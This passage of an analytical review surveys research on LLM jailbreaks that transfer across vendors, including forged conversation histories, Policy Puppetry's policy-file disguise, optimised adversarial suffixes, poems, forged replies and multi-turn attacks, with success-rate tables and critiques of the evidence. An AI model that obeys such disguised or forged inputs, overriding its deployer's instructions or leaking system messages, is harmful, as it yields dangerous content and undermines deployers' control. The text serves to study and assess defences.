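| Llama 2 7B and 70B | Meta | 0 each |
| o1 | OpenAI | 6 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 8 |
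| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B | Alibaba | 10 each |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Meta | 11 each |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Google | 11 |

The attack also worked on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Microsoft's Phi 4, and DeepSeek and Yi models. OpenAI's o1 refused five tasks, including the requests for ricin, methamphetamine and a pipe bomb, but it produced a white nationalist manifesto and instructions for a phone scam. The hardest output to elicit across all the models was an explicit sex scene.

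Russinovich and Salem counted a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. That is a generous measure, but they found that most of the successful tasks needed only one attempt, so repeated tries probably don't explain the overall result. The mix of tasks is a bigger problem because it includes a rant full of swearing and a story about a fight, which some models might write without any attack, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

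Llama 2 is the most puzzling exception. It resisted every task, whereas its successor Llama 3.1 resisted none. Yet Crescendo had succeeded against the 70B version of Llama 2 on all ten manual tasks. Russinovich and Salem offer no explanation, but the results show that newer models are not always harder to jailbreak and that resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to another.

A service that stores the conversation on its own servers is not vulnerable to the attack, whatever model it runs, because it accepts only the user's new message and the attacker cannot insert a forged reply. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a blog post about the research, gives ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. An OpenAI model protected inside ChatGPT could therefore still be vulnerable through an API. A provider that leaves storage to the customer can sign the history cryptographically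 to detect any later change. Neither measure protects an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker controls everything the model receives.

Server-side storage may also leave the model's underlying weakness in place. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put an entire Crescendo conversation into a single user message, including the model's supposed replies, the model's internal activity was almost the same as in the real conversation, and the attack generally still worked. They tested a different attack on two versions of one small model, but the result suggests that a model may treat a user's account of its earlier replies much like a genuine record.

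### Microsoft's commercial interests

Microsoft had a financial interest in these findings, because evidence that safety training fails on many models gives customers a reason to buy filters. Its Skeleton Key post recommends Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service that Microsoft sells and bills by the amount of text or number of images screened.

At the same time, Microsoft sells access to other developers' models. Its *Model Catalog and Collections in Azure AI Studio*, from around the time of the tests, lists Llama 3 70B Instruct, Mistral Large and Command R Plus, three of the seven models on which Skeleton Key worked. Hosting them gave Microsoft a reason to look for weaknesses that could harm its customers, but also a reason to present its own platform as the safe place to use them. These interests are a greater concern for Skeleton Key than for Crescendo and the Context Compliance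 Attack, because Microsoft published detailed results for those two but only a summary for Skeleton Key, which readers must take largely on trust.

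## What did the Policy Puppetry report show?

On 24 April 2025, Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer described Policy Puppetry, a technique that disguises a request as a policy file. They said it could get practically any harmful content from all the major models, including material on nuclear and biological weapons, mass violence and self-harm. This was a broader claim than Microsoft had made for Skeleton Key, on similarly thin evidence. Microsoft had published only a summary, without success rates. The HiddenLayer researchers included working prompts in their report and did not say whether they had warned the developers first.

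McCauley says in TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) that the team found the bypass on GPT-4o and was surprised when the same prompt worked on practically every other model. *Policy Puppetry*, an attendee's notes on a HiddenLayer webinar, traces the technique to earlier attacks on the company's own AI agents, such as a tax adviser.

### The models on the list

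HiddenLayer's table has 21 entries from eight developers. The report also includes screenshots of harmful answers for seven of them:

| Developer | Worked unchanged | Worked "with minor adjustments" | Screenshot of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 Preview | o1, o3-mini | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 |
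| Microsoft | Copilot | none | Copilot |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | Claude 3.7 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | none | none |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | none | R1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B | none | none |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | none | none |

The only published evidence for the other 14 entries, including all those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, is the word "Yes". Those three companies' models are open-weight, so outsiders can at least rerun the test on the same versions.

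McCauley and colleagues don't explain how they accessed each model. They call the OpenAI models by consumer product names such as "ChatGPT 4o" and "ChatGPT o1", but don't say whether they used ChatGPT itself or an API. Copilot is the only entry that is clearly a product, and the table includes no Microsoft model on its own to compare it with, so readers can't tell from the table how much protection the companies' other defences provided.

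### Text that looks like policy

According to the report, models learn to defer to text that looks like configuration or policy, whoever wrote it. The deployer's real rules also reach the model as text, so if the model's deference depends partly on how text looks, a user can gain some of the deployer's authority by imitating the style of those rules.

McCauley and colleagues found that the attack did not require a particular file format, as long as the model could read the text as policy. This fits their explanation better than it fits a quirk in how models handle one format. But their cross-vendor prompts also used role-play and disguised wording, and they did not report testing the three techniques separately. One commenter in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a copy of a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, dismissed the method as a variant of a role-play trick that was already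 more than four years old.

Later measurements don't show which part of Policy Puppetry mattered most. In 2026, Maple and colleagues compared families of jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. Two families had the highest average success rates: one was role-play and template attacks, and the other was attacks that wrap a request in a structured format. Policy Puppetry has features of both. Maple and colleagues keep their list of attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they tested it.

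### What "post-instruction hierarchy" means

HiddenLayer called Policy Puppetry the first "post-instruction hierarchy" technique that was both universal and transferable. "Post-instruction hierarchy" means that the attack worked on models that developers had already trained to rank system messages above user text.

The most direct evidence is a demonstration with a healthcare chatbot. Its system message required a fixed refusal to every request for medical advice, but the researchers obtained a treatment plan with a disguised user message. In that case, the model followed the user over the deployer. However, the researchers had written the attack for that chatbot's instructions, and they did not name the model behind it. They said they had tested such attacks on many other applications and agents, but gave no results.

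The requests about weapons are weaker evidence on this point. A model can refuse them because of its safety training, even when no system message forbids an answer, and McCauley and colleagues do not say whether their tests included such a message. They also do not identify which developers besides OpenAI had trained their models on a comparable ranking.

The claim to be first is doubtful too. A month earlier, Microsoft had reported that the Context Compliance Attack worked on models from several developers, including three OpenAI models newer than the first one trained on the ranking. That attack forges the conversation history instead of imitating policy, so HiddenLayer could argue that it bypasses the ranking in a different way. McCauley and colleagues also wrote that earlier jailbreaks were "almost never transferable", although Crescendo and Skeleton Key had both worked across vendors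 in 2024. The day after their report, CERT/CC published two more jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services.

### What "a single prompt" covers

HiddenLayer published a template with a blank for the forbidden request, not one fixed text that unlocks every request on every model. Filling in the blank produces a different prompt for each request, and HiddenLayer claims that each of these prompts works across models.

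The researchers say that the template works against all models, but that a filled-in prompt works without changes against "almost all". They had to rewrite the request itself for o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which they described as slightly more resistant. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek's R1 is also a reasoning model but needed no adjustment, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference.

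A separate version of the prompt was meant to make a model reveal its system message. McCauley and colleagues say it did not carry over to the more advanced reasoning models, and they show results only for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They don't report comparing the output with the real system messages, and a model can invent a plausible one.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that the technique transfers between models and that, for most of those listed, the same template does too. Whether the attack is "universal" is harder to assess, because the table has one entry per model and does not break results down by kind of request.

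### The missing measurements

McCauley and colleagues do not report success rates, how they graded responses, how many requests they tried, how many attempts each one took, or how the models answered the same requests without the attack. They advise disguising the wording for extreme requests and more advanced models because they found it gave "more consistent results", which suggests that some attempts failed.

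A model could earn a "Yes" in a table like HiddenLayer's even if the jailbreak usually failed on it. Kien Do, a software developer at Trend Micro, another security company, tested 11 models from four providers with a jailbreak that forges the start of the model's reply. Every model that accepted the forged text was at least partly vulnerable, so all of them would earn a "Yes". But the jailbreak worked only 15.7% of the time on the most vulnerable one, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

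HiddenLayer also did not explain how it graded answers, and the grading procedure can change an attack's score. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack scored 52.7% under one procedure and 6.7% under another. HiddenLayer's screenshots let readers judge a few answers, but the report describes no check on whether the instructions in them were accurate.

### Independent tests

The best independent measurement comes from Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*. They were studying their own attacks on reasoning models and used HiddenLayer's published template as a comparison. None of their five models was on HiddenLayer's list. They tested each model on five public sets of harmful requests, and the results varied widely:

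| Model | Developer | Lowest result on any set | Highest result on any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 1.4% | 28.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Alibaba | 21.7% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | 37.9% | 41.1% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models are the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over four automated judges. Chen and colleagues label the other three models' figures inconsistently, sometimes as success rates and sometimes as harmfulness scores, so comparisons with the OpenAI figures are only rough. They also don't report results without an attack for those three models.

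That baseline exists for OpenAI's models. On HarmBench, the set with the highest result, gpt-oss-20b answered 2.2% of the requests when asked directly and 28.5% with Policy Puppetry. The template therefore had a real effect, although the judges' estimates of its size ranged from 13.0% to 35.5%. On the other four sets, this model's success rate was at most 6.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the template's success rates as below 10%, which is true of each OpenAI model's average across the five sets but not of gpt-oss-20b's result on HarmBench.

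These results do not refute HiddenLayer's table. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, after the template was public, and Chen and colleagues used the template without rewriting individual requests. HiddenLayer had already found that OpenAI's reasoning models needed rewritten requests, so poor results from the unmodified template are roughly consistent with its report. Chen and colleagues also had a reason to prefer a weak baseline, since they were proposing rival attacks.

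The results count against HiddenLayer's broadest claim, that attackers now had a "point-and-shoot approach" that would work on any model, even an unidentified one. On most of the request sets, both gpt-oss models usually refused when the template was used.

Hacker News users reported mixed results from informal tests. One user could not get the attack to work on DeepSeek's hosted R1 and V3 models or on several models run locally, and others failed with Claude and Copilot. Another obtained what looked like system messages from DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. The text from Claude changed slightly each time, which suggests the model was making up at least part of it. One commenter reported that the search service Perplexity answered the question without any attack. These accounts are not detailed enough to count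 as replications.

Press coverage of the method, including SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* and Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, reported HiddenLayer's findings and added no further tests.

### HiddenLayer's commercial interests

HiddenLayer sells AI security software, and its report is partly an advertisement. McCauley and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably monitor themselves. They recommend the company's AISec Platform and include a screenshot of it detecting the attack. Chris Sestito, HiddenLayer's chief executive, told TechSpective that businesses and governments urgently needed dedicated AI security products. A Hacker News commenter compared HiddenLayer to a glass company hiring people to smash windows.

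This interest probably influenced the report's language more than its basic result. McCauley and colleagues wrote that anyone with a keyboard could now have "complete control over any model", but obtaining forbidden text is much less than complete control. But they published their prompts and named the models, so anyone who doubted them could try the attack the same day. Inventing the results would therefore have been a large risk for the company. They also disclosed that three models needed adjustments, which weakened the claim about a single prompt.

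### Is the weakness hard to patch?

McCauley and colleagues argue that developers will struggle to fix the problem because it comes from training. Martin, a co-author, told TechSpective that the cause lies deep in the training data and is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but HiddenLayer inferred it from the attack's success on many models and reported no experiment on training.

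The evidence better supports a narrower version of the argument, that blocking the published prompts would achieve little. McCauley and colleagues shortened their prompt to about 200 tokens and changed its structure, and they say it remained nearly as effective. According to *PICO* (2025), a proposal for a more secure model design, the disguise can also get past simple keyword filters because the text looks like configuration rather than an ordinary request.

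A filter broad enough to catch every variant could block legitimate work. When a Hacker News commenter suggested rejecting any prompt that resembles a policy file, another replied that this would make models much less useful to programmers, who often ask for help with such formats. A better classifier might distinguish an attack from a harmless settings file. HiddenLayer's screenshot suggests that its product can do this, but the company published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

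If an outside product can recognise the attack, the developers can build similar classifiers into their own services. Training can also help. OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted the published template on most of the request sets without an outside filter, although the HarmBench results show that their resistance was incomplete, and it is unknown whether OpenAI trained them against this particular attack. HiddenLayer was probably right that the weakness is hard to remove from a model, but a product built on the model may be easier to defend.

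## Does one attack work equally well on every vendor's model?

Researchers who have measured success rates model by model have found that the same attack works much better on some vendors' models than on others. In most of their tests, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was more than 75 percentage points. A jailbreak can succeed on almost every request against one company's model and on almost none against another's.

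### The 2023 transfer attack

An early comparison comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou and colleagues used a computer to search for text that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request. They optimised this text on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and then tried it on five closed models whose parameters they could not see. These are the shares of 388 harmful requests that succeeded:

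| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two texts optimised on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One text optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries per request. PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because the researchers collected eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

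The differences between vendors depended partly on the exact attack text. A text also optimised on Guanaco succeeded against Claude 1 on more than a third of requests, although Claude 1 looks almost as resistant as Claude 2 in the second row. Joining three texts into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on PaLM 2 from 36.1% to 14.4%.

Claude 2 was the clear exception, but Zou and colleagues got it to comply in at least one case by adding a manual step before the request. They also cautioned that GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

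### Tests on newer models

Later studies tried other attacks on many more models and found similar gaps. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests rewritten as poems, sending each one once to 25 models from nine developers. With 20 hand-written poems, the average success rate was 62%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to none. But with only 20 poems, a model that complied 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all of them (0.9²⁰).

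The researchers then had a model write verse versions of 1,200 requests from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI tests. On average, the original requests succeeded 8% of the time and the poems 43%. The poems' success rates by developer were 72% for DeepSeek, 71% for Mistral, 66% for Google, 62% for Alibaba, 52% for Moonshot, 47% for Meta, 35% for xAI, 9% for OpenAI and 5% for Anthropic.

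Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. But a developer's average depends on which of its models a study includes. OpenAI's 9% average covers three closed GPT-5 models and two open-weight gpt-oss models. The GPT-5 models alone average 3.8%, which is lower than Anthropic's 5.2%. With the hand-written poems, success rates against OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 65%.

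Three AI judges voted on whether each answer was unsafe, with the majority deciding, and all three were also among the models tested. The researchers reported strong agreement between the judges and human labels on 600 answers. Their definition of "unsafe" included willing engagement with a harmful request, so an attack could count as successful without producing usable instructions.

The networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with a large collection of attacks rather than a single one (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks and an average of about 466 multi-message attacks. The multi-message attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and 7.9% of the time on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 73.4%, was the only other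 model above 50%. Success rates ranged from 12.2% to 24.7% on OpenAI's four models and from 11.2% to 16.2% on Anthropic's five.

Conley and Chang also compared five strategies for the longer attacks. The choice of target model affected success far more than the choice of strategy. Averaged across the models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo, the gradual method that Microsoft described in 2024, to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 percentage points.

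A model's resistance to single-message attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks spread over a conversation. The longer attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite, but it complied with 34% of the single-message attacks, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco deliberately included attacks with high success rates, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

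In July 2026, Constantin reported that Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The 88% in the article's headline matches Grok's result in Cisco's May report, which covers many subjects. If the figure comes from that report, it is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons or for any of the other three chatbots.

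Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tested an attack that forges the start of a model's reply. They sent 100 harmful requests to three small open-weight models and counted a request as successful if any of three wordings worked. The success rates were 99% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 90% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 22% for Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma often began to comply and then refused partway through. Without an attack, Qwen appeared to be the least likely of the three to comply, so refusing plain requests was not a sign that it would resist a jailbreak.

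In the test that Trend Micro published in April 2026, Do used 14 variants of this approach to try to get malicious code and system messages from the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest success rate, at 15.7% of 420 attempts, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. The rate was 3.3% for Qwen3-32B, 3.1% for Gemma 3 4B, 1.4% for GPT-4o, 0.7% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.5% for GPT-4o mini. Do's report mentions 11 models but lists results for ten. One of its published successes is a script that just displays a pop-up message, which is far less serious than a weapon recipe.

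The table collects these results. The rates can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies counted attempts and judged answers differently.

| Study and attack | Models | Requests or attempts per model | Grading | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: optimised text | 5, from 3 developers | 388 requests, up to four texts each | Whether the model produced the requested behaviour | GPT-3.5, 86.6% | Claude 2, 2.1% |
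| Bisconti and colleagues: hand-written poems | 25, from 9 developers | 20 requests | Three AI judges, checked against a sample of human labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% | GPT-5-nano, 0% |
| Bisconti and colleagues: converted poems | The same 25 | 1,200 requests | The same judges | Mistral's Magistral Medium, 77.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.6% |
| Conley and Chang: attacks over several messages | 15, from 5 developers | About 466 attacks | Cisco's own labels, with no account of how much humans checked | Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, 88.3% | Nova 2 Lite, 7.9% |
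| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis: forged replies | 3, from 3 developers | 100 requests, three wordings each | One AI judge | Qwen3-8B, 99% | Gemma 7B, 22% |
| Do: forged replies | 10 listed, from 6 developers | 420 attempts | Not explained | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.7% | GPT-4o mini, 0.5%, excluding three models that the attack never reached |

No developer's models resisted every attack. Recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did comparatively well against the converted poems and in Cisco's tests, but Claude 4 Sonnet had the second-highest attack success rate in Do's study. Google's Gemini models were among the most vulnerable in all three studies, but its open-weight Gemma 7B was the most resistant model in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's study.

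### One model, several success rates

Some of the differences between models come from where they were tested, because the company hosting a model may block an attack before it reaches the model. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies of forged replies. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the model themselves and succeeded on 90% of requests. Do's success rate was 0% for the same model on Amazon's Bedrock service, which rejects requests containing this kind of forged reply. OpenAI's own API also blocks these requests, but Do was able to attack GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure.

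A model's settings can affect an attack's success almost as much as the choice of vendor. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of the longer attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A customer comparing vendors would need to know which setting each test used.

Small changes in wording can reverse which of two models looks safer. With the standard wording, forged replies worked on about three-quarters of requests to Llama and 61% of those to Qwen. A trivial change to the wording raised Qwen's rate to 98% and left Llama's roughly the same.

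Results for one attack on one model also vary between studies. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found published success rates from 23.7% to 88% for Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack on Llama 2 7B. They attribute this mainly to randomness in the search for effective text. The set-up probably contributed too, because Zou and colleagues' own results for that model varied with it. They succeeded on 56% of requests when they optimised a separate text for each one. When they optimised a single text for many requests, it succeeded on 88% of those requests and 84% of new ones.

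The scoring rule can have a similar effect. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports a success rate of 22.6% when each answer counts as either a success or a failure, and 52.7% with a weighted score. The weighted rates were 42.8% for Claude, 55.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini, a much narrower spread than in most of the other studies.

A difference of 10 or 20 points between vendors is therefore weak evidence that one vendor's model is safer, especially if the figures come from separate studies. A gap of 80 points between models that went through the same tests, as in Cisco's report, is much stronger evidence.

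### What an average can hide

Suppose a tester uses the same jailbreak to send the same 20 requests to three models. Model A complies with 19 of them, Model B with 16 and Model C with 1. The success rates are 95%, 80% and 5%, and the average is 60%.

That average doesn't match the jailbreak's success rate on any of the three models. A company that relied on the average would underestimate the rate by 35 percentage points if it used Model A and overestimate it twelvefold if it used Model C. The average also depends on which models the tester chooses. If the tester replaced Model B with another model as resistant as Model C, the average would fall to 35% with the same jailbreak.

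No more than one of the 20 requests can have worked on all three models, because Model C answered only one.

The hand-written poems had an average success rate of 62% across 25 models, but only four models were within ten points of that. Twelve had rates of 75% or more, and four had rates of 10% or less. In Bisconti and colleagues' own results, GPT-5-nano gave no unsafe answers to the hand-written poems, which contradicts their claim that poetry bypassed the safety mechanisms of all the models they evaluated. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with the converted poems than with the original requests, at 0.6% compared with 2.3%.

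### Where transfer failed

Some attacks barely transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried to build images that would make these models, which accept images as well as text, answer harmful requests. They drew heavily on the 2023 text attack and tested more than 40 open-weight models.

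Each image jailbroke the model that the researchers had optimised it on, and worked for many different requests. It had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or an image-processing component with the original. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but still did not work on models outside the group.

The attack transferred only between nearly identical models. In one experiment, the models started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image built for one of them raised the others' scores for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the original target. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data, the score had fallen to around 40%, not far above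 the 30% measured without an attack.

When the researchers had eight near-copies of a target model, they could usually build an image that worked almost as well on the target as on the copies. The method failed when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages from the copies. An outsider attacking a closed commercial model would rarely have eight near-copies of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image jailbreak does not automatically transfer to other models, even when it is universal on its original target. They tested one general approach, on open-weight models only, and do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

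Product features can also stop an attack from transferring. A data-stealing attack on Grok by the security company Adversa uses encryption to hide instructions from safety filters. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that Adversa had also used encrypted instructions on Gemini. In the Gemini attack, however, the user was the attacker and obtained forbidden content, such as instructions for an incendiary weapon.

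The Grok version does not work on Gemini. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that code run by Gemini cannot access external websites, so it cannot send out the stolen data. This restriction prevents the leak but does not make the model better at recognising hidden instructions. When SecurityWeek published its report, the attack still worked on Grok but succeeded less often on Gemini than before. Adversa did not know whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

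### What "works on all major models" usually means

A claim that a jailbreak worked across many vendors' models usually means that testers got at least one forbidden answer from each model on their list. For example, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026 and obtained a feasible attack plan from each of the four chatbots in under 12 hours.

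That is a serious result for anyone who assumed that one of the four companies had solved the problem, but it can't be used to rank them. The office gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about the electrical grid, and its summary identifies the chatbots only by letter. The result also doesn't show that a single jailbreak worked on all four.

A single technique can pose very different levels of risk on different vendors' models. In Do's test, forged replies succeeded 66 times in 420 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only twice on GPT-4o mini. Those two successes still matter, because an attacker who can automate hundreds of attempts may need only one. But someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot would probably give up on GPT-4o mini well before the attack worked.

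Claims that a jailbreak works across vendors also tend to be about a technique rather than a fixed text. The higher success rates for the 2023 attack and for forged replies came from trying several texts on each request, and Cisco's attackers could adapt their messages during the conversation. There is much weaker evidence that any single unchanged prompt reliably works on every vendor's model. The researchers who tested 20 hand-written poems sent them to every model without adapting them, and the poems had success rates of 10% or less on three GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

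## Why do separately trained models share the same weaknesses?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for cross-vendor jailbreaks: developers train their models towards the same conflicting aims, the models represent text in similar ways, they learn from overlapping data and from one another's answers, and they receive conversations in similar formats. Sceptics can reply that the models share less than this suggests, because attackers keep the jailbreaks that happen to work everywhere. Any explanation also has to account for the attacks that work on one vendor's model but fail on another's.

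### Shared training aims

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. One, which the paper calls competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Suppose a restaurant trains a chatbot to keep its sauce recipe secret and to help customers with any writing they ask for. If a customer requests a poem listing the sauce's ingredients, the two aims conflict, and the chatbot may write the poem.

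The other fault, mismatched generalisation, arises when a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. The restaurant may have trained its chatbot to protect the recipe only in English, although the model had learned Welsh from web text. A customer who asks in Welsh may get the recipe, because the model can answer in Welsh but has not learned to refuse the request in that language.

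The major developers all train for similar aims, so this theory predicts that jailbreak techniques will transfer between vendors, though exact prompts may not, because each developer's safety training covers different cases.

Wei and colleagues tried about 30 methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two developers' own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. One combination of methods worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. On 317 new requests, the rates were 93% and 87%. But a role-play prompt that was popular online worked on 75% of the original requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless question presented as role play.

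One jailbreak gave GPT-4 instructions that made refusing difficult, and it succeeded on 25% of requests. When researchers reversed those instructions, the success rate fell to zero. This supports the idea that following instructions competes with refusing, but the researchers could not inspect how the companies trained their models and describe their evidence as indirect.

A later review, *SoK* (2026), compared how well many attacks transferred between models. The best method succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average, and *SoK* attributes this to the tendency of language models to continue an answer as it began. All language models learn to predict text, which gives them this tendency.

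### Shared internal representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He argue in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) that shared weaknesses have a deeper source than safety training, in how models represent prompts. A representation is the pattern of internal activity a prompt produces when a model reads it. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a prompt that gets past one model's safety training should be more likely to get past the other's.

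The study tested 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 313 harmful requests, each in 33 jailbreak versions, and answered every version ten times, for a total of about two million answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on one model was the average score of that model's ten answers. It counted as a success on a second model if at least one of the second model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

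The researchers measured similarity separately, with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model. The similarity of two models is

neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a question about bread are questions about cake, yeast and pasta in one model, and about cake, yeast and beer in another. Two of the four distinct neighbours appear in both models, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5.

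The more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similar representations cannot be the only cause. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were Llama models.

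Angell and colleagues then tried to increase the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and repeated this with two other pairs. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared an average of about 59 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model also became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

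This is better causal evidence than the correlation, but the increase may have another cause. The training also included thousands of refusals, to preserve the imitating model's safety training. If these refusals made the model harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still have counted as strong, and those might work better on any model. Testing the same jailbreaks on unrelated models would help distinguish these explanations.

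The later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) reports that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation may be that many of the smaller models could not read the ciphers. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand encoded requests that GPT-4 sometimes answered. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference between small and large Llama 3.1 models. If that explanation is right, ciphers would transfer better between more capable models.

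Different jailbreaks may also exploit the same internal weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one type of jailbreak to derive an adjustment to a model's internal activity, and found that the adjustment also made other types less effective. That could help explain why different techniques work on the same models.

### Similar behaviour with different internals

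Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that text jailbreaks transfer because separately trained models respond to the same inputs in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ. They illustrate this with a simple model that converts an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them using a list of weights, w:

output = w · φ(x)

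Two models can give the same output for every input even if their internal numbers are arranged differently, as long as their weights compensate for the difference. Any change to the input then affects both models' outputs equally, but an attack that changes the internal numbers directly may affect only one of them. For example, adding (1, 0) to the internal numbers raises the output by 1 if the weights are (1, 0), but has no effect if they are (0, 1).

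Real models have thousands of internal dimensions, which makes a chance match very unlikely. If two models with H dimensions differ by a random rotation, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

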